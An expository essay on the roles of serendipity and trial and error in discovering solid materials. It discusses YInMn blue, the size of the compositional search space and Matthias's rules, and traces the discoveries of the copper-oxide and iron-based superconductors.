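# Serendipity and Trial and Error in the Discovery of Solid Materials, and What They Imply for Automated Discovery

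## What do serendipity and trial and error mean in the study of solids, and why were they needed?

Serendipity and trial and error are two ways of finding new solid materials when no theory can predict them. Physicists and chemists found many important solids in these ways, including superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance. Computer programs now propose new compounds, and robots make some of them. To judge whether such systems can do what the earlier discoverers did, we need to know what that work involved. A blue powder from Oregon is a useful first example because its discoverers have described most stages of the discovery.

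In 2009 Mas Subramanian, a materials chemist at Oregon State University, was looking for a compound that could act as both a capacitor and a magnet in a computer. According to TED's *How on earth do you discover a brand-new blue pigment?* (2018), he expected yttrium indium oxide to provide the electrical behaviour and manganese oxide to provide the magnetism. His group mixed the ingredients, heated them at about 1,200 °C for twelve hours and got a bright blue powder, although manganese compounds are normally black or brown. Subramanian suspected that a student had made a mistake, but repeat runs ruled that out. He filed for a patent, and the pigment went on sale in 2017 as YInMn blue, named after the symbols for yttrium, indium and manganese.

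### Serendipity

The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints. He took it from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, who kept finding out, "by accidents and sagacity", things they had not set out to learn. Walpole added that finding a thing you are looking for does not count. His own example fits rather badly, because it involves good detective work but hardly any accident. A prince works out that a mule blind in the right eye has passed along the road, since the grass has been eaten only on the left, where it was worse. Campa (2008), in *Making Science by Serendipity*, calls the example inadequate and describes the confusion that followed, with dictionaries defining serendipity as a talent, as an event and as sheer luck.

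The sociologist Robert Merton defined serendipity more exactly in the 1940s. A serendipitous observation, in his account, is unanticipated, a by-product of research into something else. It is also anomalous, meaning that it conflicts with accepted theory or other established facts, and strategic, meaning that it has consequences beyond itself. Merton added that this last quality depends on what the observer brings to the observation. Subramanian, for example, had spent nearly three decades at DuPont, a company with a pigment business. In Teknoscienze's *The new blue discovered by chance is now looking for a name* (2017), he says that without that background he would not have known that the colour was highly unusual or that it could sell.

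Merton also thought Walpole's restriction was too narrow, because accidents often help people find what they are looking for. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) worked through Merton's archive and collected more than a hundred cases. He sorted them by whether the discoverer was pursuing a definite problem and which problem the discovery solved.

| Type | Was a search for something definite under way? | What did the find solve? | Example |
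|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | YInMn blue |
| Mertonian | Yes | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route | Vulcanised rubber |
| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | Saccharin |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that arose later | Safety glass |

YInMn blue fits easily into the Walpolian class, though it is not one of Yaqub's cases. Charles Goodyear had been trying for a decade to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general chemistry of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands. Edouard Benedictus dropped a flask in 1903 and saw that the fragments held together because a dried film of cellulose nitrate coated the inside. He learned only afterwards how flying glass injured people in car accidents. Yaqub admits that the boundaries between the classes are blurred.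 A sugar importer paid for Fahlberg's research, so a sweetener may not have been far from what the sponsor wanted.

For solids, the best definition of serendipity is one close to Walpole's: finding something valuable that nobody was seeking, through an unplanned event and with the understanding needed to recognise it. Goodyear had the accident and the understanding, but he was looking for heat-resistant rubber, so his case is Mertonian and not serendipity in this strict sense.

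### Trial and error

Trial and error means making and testing many candidates, guided by rules of thumb but without a theory that reliably predicts which will succeed. People often call its successes serendipity. One of Yaqub's examples is Salvarsan, the early syphilis drug, which was the 606th preparation that Paul Ehrlich's laboratory tested. Ehrlich was looking for such a drug but could not foresee which preparation would work, whereas Subramanian did not know that he was about to make a pigment.

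Trial and error can be more or less guided. Jansen (2018), in *Synergies and competition between current approaches to materials discovery*, ranks the strategies of solid-state chemists by how much control they give. Unguided trial and error, or "shake-and-bake", ranks lowest, and search by analogy with known compounds comes next. Few chemists mix elements entirely at random, so most trial and error in practice falls between these two.

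A long search for one thing also gives researchers many chances to find something else. *Epilogue* (2015), a retrospective on superconducting materials, describes a project that examined more than 1,000 materials in search of superconductors, and suggests that excellent solid-state chemists may make serendipitous discoveries even when they miss their target. Researchers disagree about how common this is. Greene, Arham and colleagues (2011), in *Design of new superconducting materials, and point contact spectroscopy*, credit serendipity with almost all historical discoveries of superconductors, while Cheetham, Seshadri and Wudl (2022), in *Chemical Synthesis and Materials Discovery*, call serendipitous discoveries of important materials extremely rare.

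### Make, measure, notice, pursue

A solid counts as discovered only after someone has made it, measured the property that makes it valuable, noticed that the result matters, and followed it up. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, similarly divide serendipity into an accidental observation, the recognition that it is notable, and the expertise and contacts to make the most of it. For solids, it helps to separate making from measuring, because a compound can exist for decades before anyone tests it for the right property.

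According to Oregon State University's announcement, the graduate student Andrew Smith made the samples he meant to make, for electrical measurements. The only surprise was a property of the product. Chance did not affect the synthesis, as it can through a spill, an impurity or a furnace at the wrong temperature. Understanding also guided the synthesis, since somebody had to have reasons for combining those four elements.

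Measurement took no extra effort in this case, because anyone who opens a furnace sees the colour of what is inside, whatever the experiment was for. Most valuable properties show up only in a deliberate test. To learn that a powder superconducts, someone has to cool it and test its electrical or magnetic behaviour, and a group interested in, say, catalysts has no reason to do so. Chance at this step often means that someone happened to run a test their work did not require.

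Observers can recognize an odd result only if they know what to expect. Ross and colleagues argue that an event must be fairly close to the expected to arouse curiosity, and that the observer must have the skills to make something of it. A blue manganese oxide surprises a chemist who has handled manganese oxides for forty years, but most other people wouldn't know that the color is unusual. According to the article in Teknoscienze, Subramanian also reasoned that a pigment which forms at such a high temperature must be very stable, which older blues were not.

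Pursuing a chance observation takes time, money and a reason to spend them. According to Pievani in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, Benedictus put his flask in a cupboard and took it out only when the car market had created a need for it. Merton called the opposite outcome "serendipity lost", and his example was the many people who had witnessed the antibiotic effect of penicillin without discovering it.

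Almost all the evidence on these steps comes from stories told by people who already knew the outcome. Ross and colleagues point out that people seldom recount accidents that lead nowhere, or don't call them serendipity. Details also change between tellings. In the Teknoscienze version, Subramanian knew immediately that the blue was a breakthrough, but in the TED version he first thought somebody had made a mistake. The TED version is more believable, and the difference is important for the noticing step because an experimenter who first suspects contamination may well throw the sample away.

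### Crystals, phases and the furnace

The atoms in a crystalline solid repeat in a regular pattern, called its crystal structure. Table salt shares its structure with barium oxide and more than 200 other compounds. The same element or elements can form several structures with very different properties, as carbon does in graphite and diamond.

A phase is a solid with one definite crystal structure and a definite range of composition. A sample may contain several phases, and this has misled good physicists. Superconductivity appears only below a critical temperature, Tc, which varies by material. Small amounts of iron gave titanium an abnormally high Tc, and researchers at first suspected a new magnetic mechanism. *The never ending search for high temperature superconductivity* recounts that the iron had gathered in a minority phase that ran through the sample along the boundaries between its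 grains, and that this phase's behavior was consistent with existing rules of thumb.

Doping means changing a solid's properties by replacing or adding a small share of its atoms. YInMn blue is an example. Smith, Mizoguchi and colleagues found in *Mn3+ in Trigonal Bipyramidal Coordination* that the colour appears when manganese replaces some of the indium in yttrium indium oxide, YInO3, at sites with five oxygen neighbours. Changing the ratio of indium to manganese changes the intensity of the blue. Unintended doping can also change a solid's properties. Molybdenum seemed for a time not to superconduct, because a few hundred iron atoms per million were enough to suppress the effect.

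To make such solids, chemists typically weigh out powders, grind them together, often press the mixture into a pellet, and heat it for hours or days. Atoms move slowly from one grain to the next, so the reaction may take several rounds of grinding and heating to complete. The chemist sets the ingredients, temperature, pressure, surrounding gas and time, but has little control over which atoms bond to each other.

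### Why chemists could not design a solid

Organic chemists have much more control over what they make. They build a molecule a few bonds at a time, using reagents that react with one group of atoms and not the others, so they can draw the target first and then work backwards to a sequence of reactions. DiSalvo (2000), in *Challenges and opportunities in solid-state chemistry*, explains the contrast in terms of kinetics and thermodynamics. In organic chemistry, the relative speeds of competing reactions decide the product. Few organic compounds would exist if chemists could make only the most stable arrangement of atoms, which is the one with the lowest free energy. In a furnace, bonds break and re-form throughout the sample, and the mixture mostly settles into the phase or combination of phases that is stable under those conditions.

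DiSalvo, a chemist at Cornell University, said that chemists were largely unable to predict even the composition and crystal structure of a new solid of this kind. Any calculation of a solid's properties starts from those two, so without them chemists could not predict the properties either. DiSalvo concluded that materials with novel properties were usually found by chance.

DiSalvo's examples show how soon the ordinary rules fail to predict which compounds will form. Heating lithium oxide, Li2O, with molybdenum oxide, MoO3, can produce three compounds, which contain the two oxides in the ratios 1:1, 1:4 and 2:5. The usual guide to composition is that positive and negative charges must balance. Because each oxide is neutral, the charges balance at every ratio, so the rule can't explain why 1:4 should exist and 1:3 should not. Compounds of metals with each other are even harder to predict.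 Nickel and zirconium form eight, including Ni21Zr8 and Ni11Zr9, and no rule he knew of would have predicted those formulas.

Two-element compounds do follow patterns. About 90% have simple formulas, and most of the common ones adopt one of roughly 80 structure types. For compounds whose structures were already known, Pierre Villars and co-workers could assign the right type about 95% of the time from three numbers: the count of valence electrons, and the differences between the two elements in electronegativity (the pull an atom exerts on electrons) and in size. Three-element compounds require seven numbers, because there are three pairs of elements to compare. In 2000, DiSalvo counted about 1,000 three-element structure types, with new ones still appearing, and judged the data too sparse for the same approach to work.

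### Are all possible compounds already there?

Martin Jansen, of the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart, has drawn a more radical conclusion, based on the idea of an energy landscape. Three coordinates fix the position of each atom, so each arrangement of N atoms is a point in a space of 3N dimensions. Every arrangement has an energy, and these energies form a landscape over that space. An arrangement that can last for any length of time sits at the bottom of a valley, because any small displacement of its atoms raises the energy. The deepest valley corresponds to the stable compound, and higher ones correspond to metastable compounds such as diamond, which persists although graphite is lower in energy.

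In this picture, the laws of physics already fix a valley for every compound that anyone will ever make. Jansen infers that chemists discover compounds rather than invent them, and that it is "definitely inappropriate" to speak of designing a compound. He first argued this with Christian Schön in 2006. Ball (2006), in *Are chemists designers?*, summarised their contrast between a true designer, who freely shapes material into forms that would never otherwise have existed, and a chemist, who explores minima fixed in advance.

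Jansen's own work is good evidence that this does not rule out planning. Lithium nitride, Li3N, is an ordinary compound, and by analogy sodium should form Na3N, but for a long time nobody could make it. Jansen and his colleagues searched the sodium–nitrogen energy landscape with a computer program that started from random arrangements of atoms, moved the atoms at random, and accepted or rejected each move according to the energy. It found several valleys for Na3N, all higher in energy than separate sodium and nitrogen. This explains the earlier failures and suggests avoiding heat, which would only help such a compound fall apart. Jansen's group deposited the atoms on a surface cooled with liquid nitrogen or liquid helium, where they froze in disorder, then warmed the deposit slowly until it crystallised as Na3N. Within eleven years of the prediction, experimenters had made most of the predicted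 structures, which appeared in the predicted order as the pressure rose.

So a chemist cannot choose where the landscape's valleys lie, but can plan which one to aim for, given a good enough calculation. The ban on the word "design" therefore looks overstated even within the theory. Jansen writes that a chemist cannot tune a compound's composition or properties at will, yet chemists can continuously vary the share of manganese in YInMn blue to make the colour stronger or weaker. In *From Serendipity to Rational Design*, Li, Lorger and colleagues used their knowledge of which site in the crystal produces the blue to shift the colour to violet and purple. They did this by chemical pressure, which means substituting atoms of a different size to squeeze or stretch the structure. Jansen could correctly reply that each of those compositions was already on the landscape, but the laws of mechanics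 also determine in advance which bridges will stand, and we still say that architects design them.

The practical limits are more serious than the verbal one. Na3N contains only two elements, and analogy had already suggested its formula. Jansen concedes that his methods cannot yet treat large, technologically relevant systems as rigorously as he would like, and that nobody has systematically tackled the planning of synthesis routes. The search can also miss compounds. K4O6 forms only above a certain temperature and decomposes on cooling, because the disorder of its electrons stabilizes it, and a map of energy alone may show no valley for it. The calculation also works only from a structure to its properties, so a chemist who wants a superconductor cannot use it to get from that property to a formula.

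### The size of the search

Without a way of predicting which compounds exist, the alternative is to look. DiSalvo counted the places. Leave out the radioactive elements and the unreactive gases, and about 80 elements remain. The number of ways to choose three of them is 80 × 79 × 78 / 6 = 82,160. Those figures cover only the choice of elements, before anyone decides on proportions. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that a laboratory varies the proportions in steps of one tenth, with every chosen element present:

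| Elements in the compound | Combinations of elements | Mixtures for each combination | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,160 | 9 | 28,440 |
| 3 | 82,160 | 36 | 2,957,760 |
| 4 | 1,581,580 | 84 | 132,852,720 |
| 5 | 24,040,016 | 126 | 3,029,042,016 |

At a hundred samples a day, the five-element row alone would take about 83,000 years, even if each sample were heated only once, at one temperature and in one gas. Steps of a tenth are also coarse. Ni3Zr is 75% nickel and Ni21Zr8 is 72.4%, so both fall between the 70% and 80% steps. A mixture in the wrong proportions may still contain the right phase alongside others, but somebody has to detect it.

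By 2000, chemists had examined most two-element systems in some detail, but fewer than 10% of the three-element systems even partially. The number of possible combinations overstates how many new compounds remain to be found, because the energy gained by forming a new phase tends to shrink as elements are added, and many mixtures separate into compounds of two or three elements. DiSalvo searched a mineral database for the most complicated natural examples and found a limit of roughly eight to ten components. But his count of combinations omits metastable phases, which Jansen believes make up by far the largest share of possible matter.

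Rules of thumb help by narrowing the search. A chemist who decides that a four-element compound must contain oxygen reduces the possible combinations from 1.58 million to 79,079. If it must also contain one particular metal, only 3,003 remain, which a few determined laboratories could get through. However, the searchers will miss anything outside this smaller set unless they find it by accident.

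### Why theory gave little help

Around 1950 there was no microscopic theory of superconductivity, and its occurrence made little sense. Hans Meissner had found, for example, that copper sulphide is a superconductor although copper is not. According to *What Tc can teach about superconductivity*, this lack of understanding led Enrico Fermi to encourage two younger colleagues, John Hulm and Bernd Matthias, to search for new superconductors, and they soon found a number of alloys and compounds. In the same era, after superconductivity turned up in the obscure compound V3Si, researchers made Nb3Sn, a compound of niobium and tin, simply by heating the elements in a quartz tube. Nobody had anticipated that Nb3Sn would carry large currents in strong magnetic fields. This ability helped make the magnets in medical scanners possible.

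John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer supplied the missing theory, known as BCS, in 1957. An electron moving through a crystal draws the positive ions slightly towards it, and the distortion attracts another electron. Below Tc the electrons pair up, and the pairs flow without resistance. In the simplest form of the theory,

Tc = 1.13 Θ exp(−1/NV)

Here Θ is the Debye temperature, which expresses the highest frequency of the crystal's vibrations as a temperature. N is the density of electron states at the Fermi level, or the number of states per unit of energy at the top of the filled range. V is the strength of the attraction between electrons after subtracting their mutual repulsion. The product NV, called the coupling, has no units and is small in ordinary superconductors.

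The exponential in the formula makes Tc very sensitive to errors in the coupling, NV. With Θ = 300 K, the formula gives a Tc of about 12 K when NV is 0.30 but about 6 K when NV is 0.25, so an error of one sixth in the coupling halves the answer. For small errors, the percentage error in Tc is the percentage error in NV divided by NV itself. To get Tc right to within 10% when NV is 0.30, a theorist would need the coupling to within about 3%. An error in Θ matters much less, because Tc is proportional to Θ. The coupling is hard to predict accurately because V is the small difference between two large effects, and N depends on the details of the crystal structure, which DiSalvo said nobody could predict for an unknown compound.

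Understanding the mechanism therefore brought no immediate progress in finding new superconductors, according to *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019). Researchers used the theory to describe known superconductors and searched for new ones with Matthias's semi-empirical rules, one of which was to stay away from theorists. The review says this changed after 2001, when a Tc of 39 K in magnesium diboride, a simple compound, revived interest in accurate calculation. It considers first-principles calculations fully predictive by 2019 for conventional superconductors, in which crystal vibrations bind the electron pairs. These calculations start from quantum mechanics and are not fitted to measurements of the material. *Real-space orbital tiling approach for the design of novel superconductors* (2025) still attributes the discovery of unconventional superconductors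 to rules of thumb and serendipity.

The rules also had a weakness, because they came from superconductors that were already known. Researchers had to set them aside as entirely new classes appeared, and *Room Temperature Superconductivity* (2022) attributes these discoveries almost entirely to serendipity. *Epilogue* describes the copper oxides, which hold the temperature record at ordinary pressure, as completely opposite to what Matthias had advised people to look for.

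## How were the copper-oxide and iron-based superconductors found?

Bernd Matthias, one of the two physicists Fermi had encouraged to look for superconductors, found hundreds of them with his collaborators. Other physicists condensed his experience into a short list of advice called Matthias's rules. Two later families of superconductors, the copper oxides of 1986 and the iron-based compounds of 2006 to 2008, break most of these rules. Neither group of discoverers came from mainstream superconductivity research, and only one was looking for a superconductor.

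### Matthias's rules

In *Epilogue*, Matthias's former student Brian Maple lists Matthias's rules for finding superconductors. Transition metals, which fill the middle block of the periodic table, are better candidates than simple metals. Compounds with about five or seven valence electrons per atom are good candidates, and so are highly symmetrical crystals, especially cubic ones. Under these rules, researchers should also avoid oxygen, magnetism, insulators and theorists.

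In Nb3Sn, each niobium atom contributes five valence electrons and the tin atom contributes four, giving 19 electrons for four atoms, or 4.75 per atom. V3Si and Nb3Ge, a compound of niobium and germanium, have the same count. Physicists came to understand the electron-count rule as a way of picking metals with many electron states at the Fermi level, the N of the BCS formula. All three compounds also share the cubic A15 structure. *Materials Design for New Superconductors* (2016) traces the rules to this family, which held the record for transition temperature at the time. Nb3Ge reached 23.3 K in 1973.

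The warnings against oxygen and magnetism also had reasons. Oxygen takes electrons from metals, and the resulting solids are mostly insulators. In a conventional superconductor, the two electrons of a pair have opposite spins, so they act like tiny magnets pointing in opposite directions. A magnetic atom favours one direction and tends to break the pair, which is why traces of iron can stop molybdenum from superconducting.

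The list is partly a caricature. One well-known wording comes from a lecture by the physicist Steve Girvin, and *Materials Design for New Superconductors* calls it not completely fair to Matthias. Maple considers the first three rules well founded and the others much less so. Matthias was interested in oxide superconductors, some with a Tc of about 12 K, for several years before he died in 1980. In 1963 he proposed that magnetism could bind electron pairs. His evidence came from iron in titanium and turned out to have another explanation, but many physicists now believe that magnetism does bind the pairs in the copper oxides and the iron compounds. He had friends among the theorists but railed against them in public because theory had not helped anyone find a high Tc.

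Even so, the rules influenced where people looked. Richard Greene, who began searching for superconductors in the late 1960s, remembers them as a guiding principle. But the record Tc stopped rising after 1973, and many physicists suspected a natural limit. If the attraction between electrons and crystal vibrations becomes too strong, the crystal may distort into a different structure instead of superconducting. Robert Dynes admits in *Epilogue* that he and others thought nobody would find a superconductor with a Tc above 30 K.

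### Why Bednorz and Müller turned to oxides

K. Alex Müller and J. Georg Bednorz worked at IBM's laboratory in Rüschlikon, near Zurich, where physicists had studied insulating oxides for two decades. Many of these oxides were perovskites, crystals in which metal atoms sit inside octahedra of six oxygen atoms and neighbouring octahedra share corners. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) describe how these crystals led them to superconductors.

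The perovskite strontium titanate superconducts at 0.3 K if it has lost some of its oxygen. In 1978 Bednorz, then a doctoral student, grew niobium-doped crystals of it for IBM physicists, and the Tc rose to 0.7 K and eventually to 1.2 K. It was odd for the material to superconduct at all, because it had so few mobile electrons. Two other oxides, one of lithium and titanium and one of barium, lead and bismuth, had reached 13 K in the 1970s with about a tenth as many mobile electrons as a typical metal. Both had a small N, so Bednorz and Müller inferred from BCS theory that V, the attraction between electrons, must be unusually large. They hoped to find oxides in which it was larger still.

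The Jahn–Teller effect guided the search. A doubly charged copper ion, Cu2+, at the center of an octahedron of oxygen atoms has three electrons in two orbitals of equal energy, so either orbital could hold the pair. Hermann Jahn and Edward Teller had shown that such an arrangement is unstable. The octahedron stretches or flattens, which lowers one orbital's energy below the other's. The triply charged ion, Cu3+, has only two electrons in these orbitals, one in each, so its octahedron stays regular.

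When an electron hops from one ion to the next, the distortion has to follow it, and the two travelling together are called a Jahn–Teller polaron. In 1983 Karl-Heinz Höck and colleagues worked out when these polarons should form in a simple chain of atoms. The distortion hardly affects electrons that move very easily, but a strong enough distortion slows them down and tends to trap them. Polarons form when the energy gained by distorting is about equal to the bandwidth, which measures how readily electrons move. The theorist B. K. Chakraverty had already sketched a diagram that placed high-temperature superconductivity between a metal with weak coupling and an insulator with very strong coupling. Bednorz and Müller thought that Jahn–Teller polarons might put an oxide in that middle region. Their candidates were Ni3+, Fe4+ and Cu2+, three ions with a strong Jahn–Teller effect.

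### Two years of nickel, one day of copper

They began in late summer 1983 with lanthanum nickel oxide, LaNiO3, a metal in which electrons move too easily for the distortion to appear. To slow the electrons, they replaced some of the nickel with aluminium. The resistance rose until the material became a semiconductor, but it never superconducted. They then replaced lanthanum with yttrium, a smaller atom, to strain the crystal, and got much the same result. When they replaced some of the nickel with copper, the material stayed metallic down to 4 K but did not superconduct.

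For much of the search, Bednorz and Müller had to take measurements in the late evening on another group's equipment. In 1985 they started to doubt that their target existed, and they think the project probably survived only because a colleague let them use a new automatic instrument during the day. According to the University of Zurich's *New Direction in Sicily*, the search lasted three years and covered 80 compounds. It was trial and error, although they used a physical hypothesis to choose the candidates.

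In late 1985 Bednorz turned to the literature and came across a paper by Claude Michel, L. Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau, chemists at Caen in France, describing an oxygen-deficient perovskite. *Information card for entry 1001854* in the Crystallography Open Database gives its formula as BaLa4Cu5O13.4. The compound appealed to him because it conducted like a metal and contained both Cu2+, which distorts its surroundings, and Cu3+, which does not. The mixture follows from the charges. One barium and four lanthanum ions contribute 14 positive charges, and the oxygen needs 26.8, so the five copper ions must supply 12.8, or 2.56 each. The French chemists, who were interested in catalysis, had measured the compound's conductivity from 300 °C down to −100 °C.

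Bednorz prepared a series of samples within a day, varying the ratio of barium to lanthanum. Then a visit by IBM's director of research and a long holiday delayed the measurement until mid-January 1986. As the sample cooled, its resistance fell and then rose again, as in many of the earlier failures. At 11 K it suddenly dropped by half. Repeat measurements gave the same result. Within two weeks, Bednorz and Müller raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K by changing the composition and heat treatment.

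Europhysics News' *The Prizes of High T* notes that the resistance reached zero only at around 10 K, not at 35 K, and physicists had seen many reports of high critical temperatures that nobody could reproduce. Bednorz and Müller therefore looked for other explanations for the drop. They found that it started at a lower temperature when they used a larger measuring current. This made a change from one metallic state to another unlikely, but was consistent with weakly connected superconducting grains. Müller had studied such granular superconductors for several years. A physicist without that experience could easily have dismissed such a broad and partial drop.

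They submitted their paper in April 1986, with "Possible" as the first word of its title. The paper lacked an important test for the Meissner effect, a superconductor's expulsion of a magnetic field. When a new magnetometer was ready in September, Bednorz and a visiting scientist, Masaaki Takashige, decided to practise on lead, a known superconductor, before measuring their own samples. The oxide showed the Meissner effect.

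### The compound they had not meant to make

Bednorz had started with the same proportions of metals as the French chemists, but he had prepared them by a wet-chemical method, in which the metals precipitate together from a solution before heating. This produced a mixture of three phases, which Muller and Bednorz (1987), in *High-temperature superconductivity*, identify as copper oxide, a metallic perovskite and a layered compound, La2−xBaxCuO4. The starting proportions help explain the mixture, because the layered compound needs two atoms of lanthanum or barium for each copper atom and the recipe supplied only one. A batch that formed the layered compound therefore had copper left over.

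Only the layered compound superconducts. *Oxidation and reduction of BaLa4Cu5O13+δ* describes the French paper's compound as metallic and nonsuperconducting. If Bednorz had reproduced that compound perfectly, he would probably have recorded another material that stayed a normal metal down to 4 K. Bednorz and Müller later called the failed synthesis "a stroke of luck".

Chance therefore affected both how the material was made and which papers Bednorz read. The measurement was deliberate, and he and Müller knew what signal they wanted. They used ordinary crystallography to identify the phase that produced it. They varied the amount of barium, compared X-ray patterns with resistance curves, and found that the superconducting transition disappeared when the perovskite phase became dominant. *Searching for the Genes of Unconventional High Temperature Superconductors* calls both the copper-oxide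 and the iron-based superconductors accidental discoveries. This is too strong for the copper oxides, because Bednorz and Müller were looking for a high-Tc oxide and found one by an unexpected route. In Yaqub's classification, such a discovery is Mertonian and so not serendipity in the strict sense.

### Was the theory wrong, and did it help anyway?

The Jahn–Teller idea has not held up well as an explanation of superconductivity in the copper oxides. If crystal vibrations bind the electron pairs, heavier atoms should lower Tc, because they vibrate more slowly. In the simplest version of BCS theory, Tc is proportional to M^(−α), where M is the mass of the vibrating atoms and α is 0.5. Experimenters tested this by replacing ordinary oxygen-16 with oxygen-18. In the lanthanum compound, they found that α was between 0.14 and 0.35. In an accurate measurement on a related yttrium compound with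 a Tc of 92 K, Tc shifted by 0.3 to 0.5 K. The simple theory predicts a shift of about 5 K if only oxygen atoms take part in the vibrations.

Bednorz and Müller concluded in 1987 that more than one interaction was probably involved, and they did not rule out a role for polarons. Europhysics News described the effect as too small to show that vibrations were the main cause. Holton (1998) was harsher, writing in *The scientific imagination*, in a chapter prepared with Hasok Chang and Edward Jurkowitz, that the Jahn–Teller effect has little to do with superconductivity in these materials. However, Paul Chu wrote in *Epilogue* in 2015 that physicists still had no commonly accepted microscopic theory, so nobody had an agreed replacement against which to judge how wrong the Jahn–Teller idea was.

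Greene argues in the same collection that a working hypothesis about where to search is useful "even if it is wrong", and he calls the copper oxides an excellent example. In that case, the hypothesis narrowed the search from all oxides to those containing one of a few metal ions. It also gave Bednorz a reason to pay attention to a paper on a catalyst, because he was looking for a conductor with copper in two charge states.

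The polaron hypothesis is probably not the correct explanation for superconductivity in the copper oxides, but it also pointed to oxides near the border between metal and insulator. Guy Deutscher, another contributor, considers the move to nearly insulating compounds the decisive step in the discovery. The copper oxides become superconducting near this border, when doping turns a magnetic insulator into a metal, and the superconductivity disappears again with too much doping.

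This is only one case, and the same hypothesis had given Bednorz and Müller equally strong reason to try nickel oxides. They spent two years on them without success, although other physicists have since found superconductivity in different nickel oxides. Histories rarely include wrong theories or accidents that led nowhere. The case shows that a wrong hypothesis can be valuable because it leads researchers to good candidates, but not how often this happens.

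### What the historians add

The Nobel lecture presents the discovery almost as a deduction, from theory to a list of ions to the successful compound. Holton and his co-authors interviewed both men and found motives that the lecture leaves out. Müller had come across strontium titanate by accident as a student. An experiment with tin was going badly, so he wandered into Heini Gränicher's office looking for other crystals and left with some samples of it. Perovskites then dominated his career. He told the interviewers that they "always worked" for him, and that he had once dreamt of the structure resting in the hand of his teacher, Wolfgang Pauli. He also said he had stopped talking to theoreticians because they held him back.

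Müller had been attached to perovskites for some thirty years before the calculation by Höck and colleagues, so the theory may partly have justified a choice he already wanted to make. But it cannot have been only a justification, because many perovskites contain neither nickel nor copper, and a fondness for the structure would not have led him to those metals. Holton's own interests may also have shaped his account, since his book is about the personal themes that guide scientists. The preference for perovskites was no more accurate a guide than the polaron theory, since the superconducting phase is layered and not a true perovskite, and the phase closer to a true perovskite did not superconduct.

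Müller also told the interviewers that he and Bednorz had hidden the early work even from IBM's managers, so that a failure would not damage Bednorz's career. The lecture suggests that this secrecy was incomplete, because one manager supported plans for better X-ray equipment and another backed the purchase of the magnetometer in late 1985, although both could have done so without knowing exactly what Bednorz and Müller hoped to find. Müller could work this way because IBM had made him a Fellow in 1982, which left him free to choose his own subject.

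Nowotny and Felt (1997), in *The context of the discovery*, call the breakthrough unexpected because of who made it, where they made it and what conventional wisdom it refuted. Holton's evidence supports this. IBM had abandoned an expensive attempt to build a computer from superconducting devices, and superconductivity was unpopular with its management. One physicist later admitted that he and his colleagues had thought Müller crazy to look for a high Tc in an oxide. Bednorz and Müller had great expertise in oxides but were outsiders to superconductivity. Being outsiders probably helped them, because they had no successful programme on metal alloys to protect.

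### From transparent semiconductors to iron

Hideo Hosono, a materials scientist at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, was looking for better transparent oxide semiconductors, his speciality, rather than a superconductor. *Exploration of new superconductors and functional materials and fabrication of superconducting tapes* (Hosono, Tanabe and colleagues, 2015) describes how that search led him to iron.

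Most transparent conductors are n-type, meaning that electrons carry the current. Electronic devices also need p-type materials, in which missing electrons, called holes, carry the current. Hosono's group had found p-type conduction in LaCuOS and LaCuOSe, in which layers of lanthanum and oxygen alternate with layers of copper and sulphur or selenium. The holes move through states that combine the d orbitals of copper with the p orbitals of its neighbours.

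Hosono saw that this strong interaction between d and p orbitals might also be useful for a magnetic semiconductor, if a magnetic metal replaced the copper. In LaCuOS the charges are +3, +1, −2 and −2, which add up to zero. Iron in these compounds has a charge of +2, so to keep the total at zero, the sulphur (−2) has to be replaced by an element with a charge of −3, such as phosphorus or arsenic. The resulting compounds are LaFePO and LaFeAsO. The group examined the electrical and magnetic properties of a series of such compounds, with metals from the same row of the periodic table as iron.

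In 2006 Hideo Hosono's group found that LaFePO superconducts at about 5 K. In 2007 they found that the nickel version, LaNiPO, superconducts at 3 K. In 2008 they replaced some of the oxygen in LaFeAsO with fluorine and reached 26 K. Fluorine has a charge of −1 and oxygen −2, so each substitution adds an electron to the iron layer. This doping suppresses the magnetic order of the original compound and allows superconductivity to appear.

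The 2006 result was serendipitous in the strict sense, because Hosono was looking for a magnetic semiconductor and found a superconductor. The iron layer turned out to be metallic even without doping. His reasoning about charges and orbitals was sound chemistry, but he did not use it to predict superconductivity. It led him to a compound that specialists had a reason to avoid, because they believed that iron, with its large magnetic moment, was the element most harmful to superconductivity. Unlike the Zurich synthesis, the Tokyo synthesis produced what the chemists intended. The surprise came when they measured the material's electrical behaviour, which the group was already studying for its own purposes.

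The 2008 discovery was less of a surprise. The group already knew that two members of the family superconducted, so replacing phosphorus with arsenic and adding a dopant looks more like search by analogy, even though Hosono places the work within the same programme on magnetic semiconductors. From his background, he knew about layered compounds and how to change one element while keeping the charges balanced. He later chose mainly solid-state chemists for his survey of more than 1,000 materials.

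After the two discoveries, physicists wrote new rules. In *Epilogue*, Hosono reports a set that the theorist Igor Mazin proposed in 2010.

| Matthias's rules | Mazin's rules |
|---|---|
| Transition metals are better than simple metals | Transition metals from vanadium to copper are good |
| High symmetry is good, especially cubic | Layered structures are good |
| Many electron states at the Fermi level are good | The density of mobile electrons should not be too high |
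| Avoid magnetism | Magnetism is essential |
| Avoid theorists | Enlist theorists, at least to compute the electronic structure |

Mazin based his rules on the copper oxides and the iron compounds, much as Matthias had based his on the A15 family, and a similar exception soon appeared. In late 2014 experimenters reported superconductivity at 190 K in hydrogen sulphide under very high pressure. The compound contains no transition metal, and the experimenters favoured the conventional explanation, based on crystal vibrations.

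### Would others soon have found the same materials?

Other groups confirmed and extended the Zurich result within ten months of Bednorz and Müller submitting their paper. Shoji Tanaka's group in Tokyo confirmed it in November 1986, and Chu's group in Houston and a team at Bell Laboratories followed in December. Replacing barium with strontium raised the transition temperature (Tc) to about 40 K, and the Houston group reached 52 K by applying pressure. According to Garisto (2023), Chu's collaborators in Alabama made the yttrium compound on 29 January 1987. Its Tc is 92 K, so cheap liquid nitrogen can cool it enough to superconduct.

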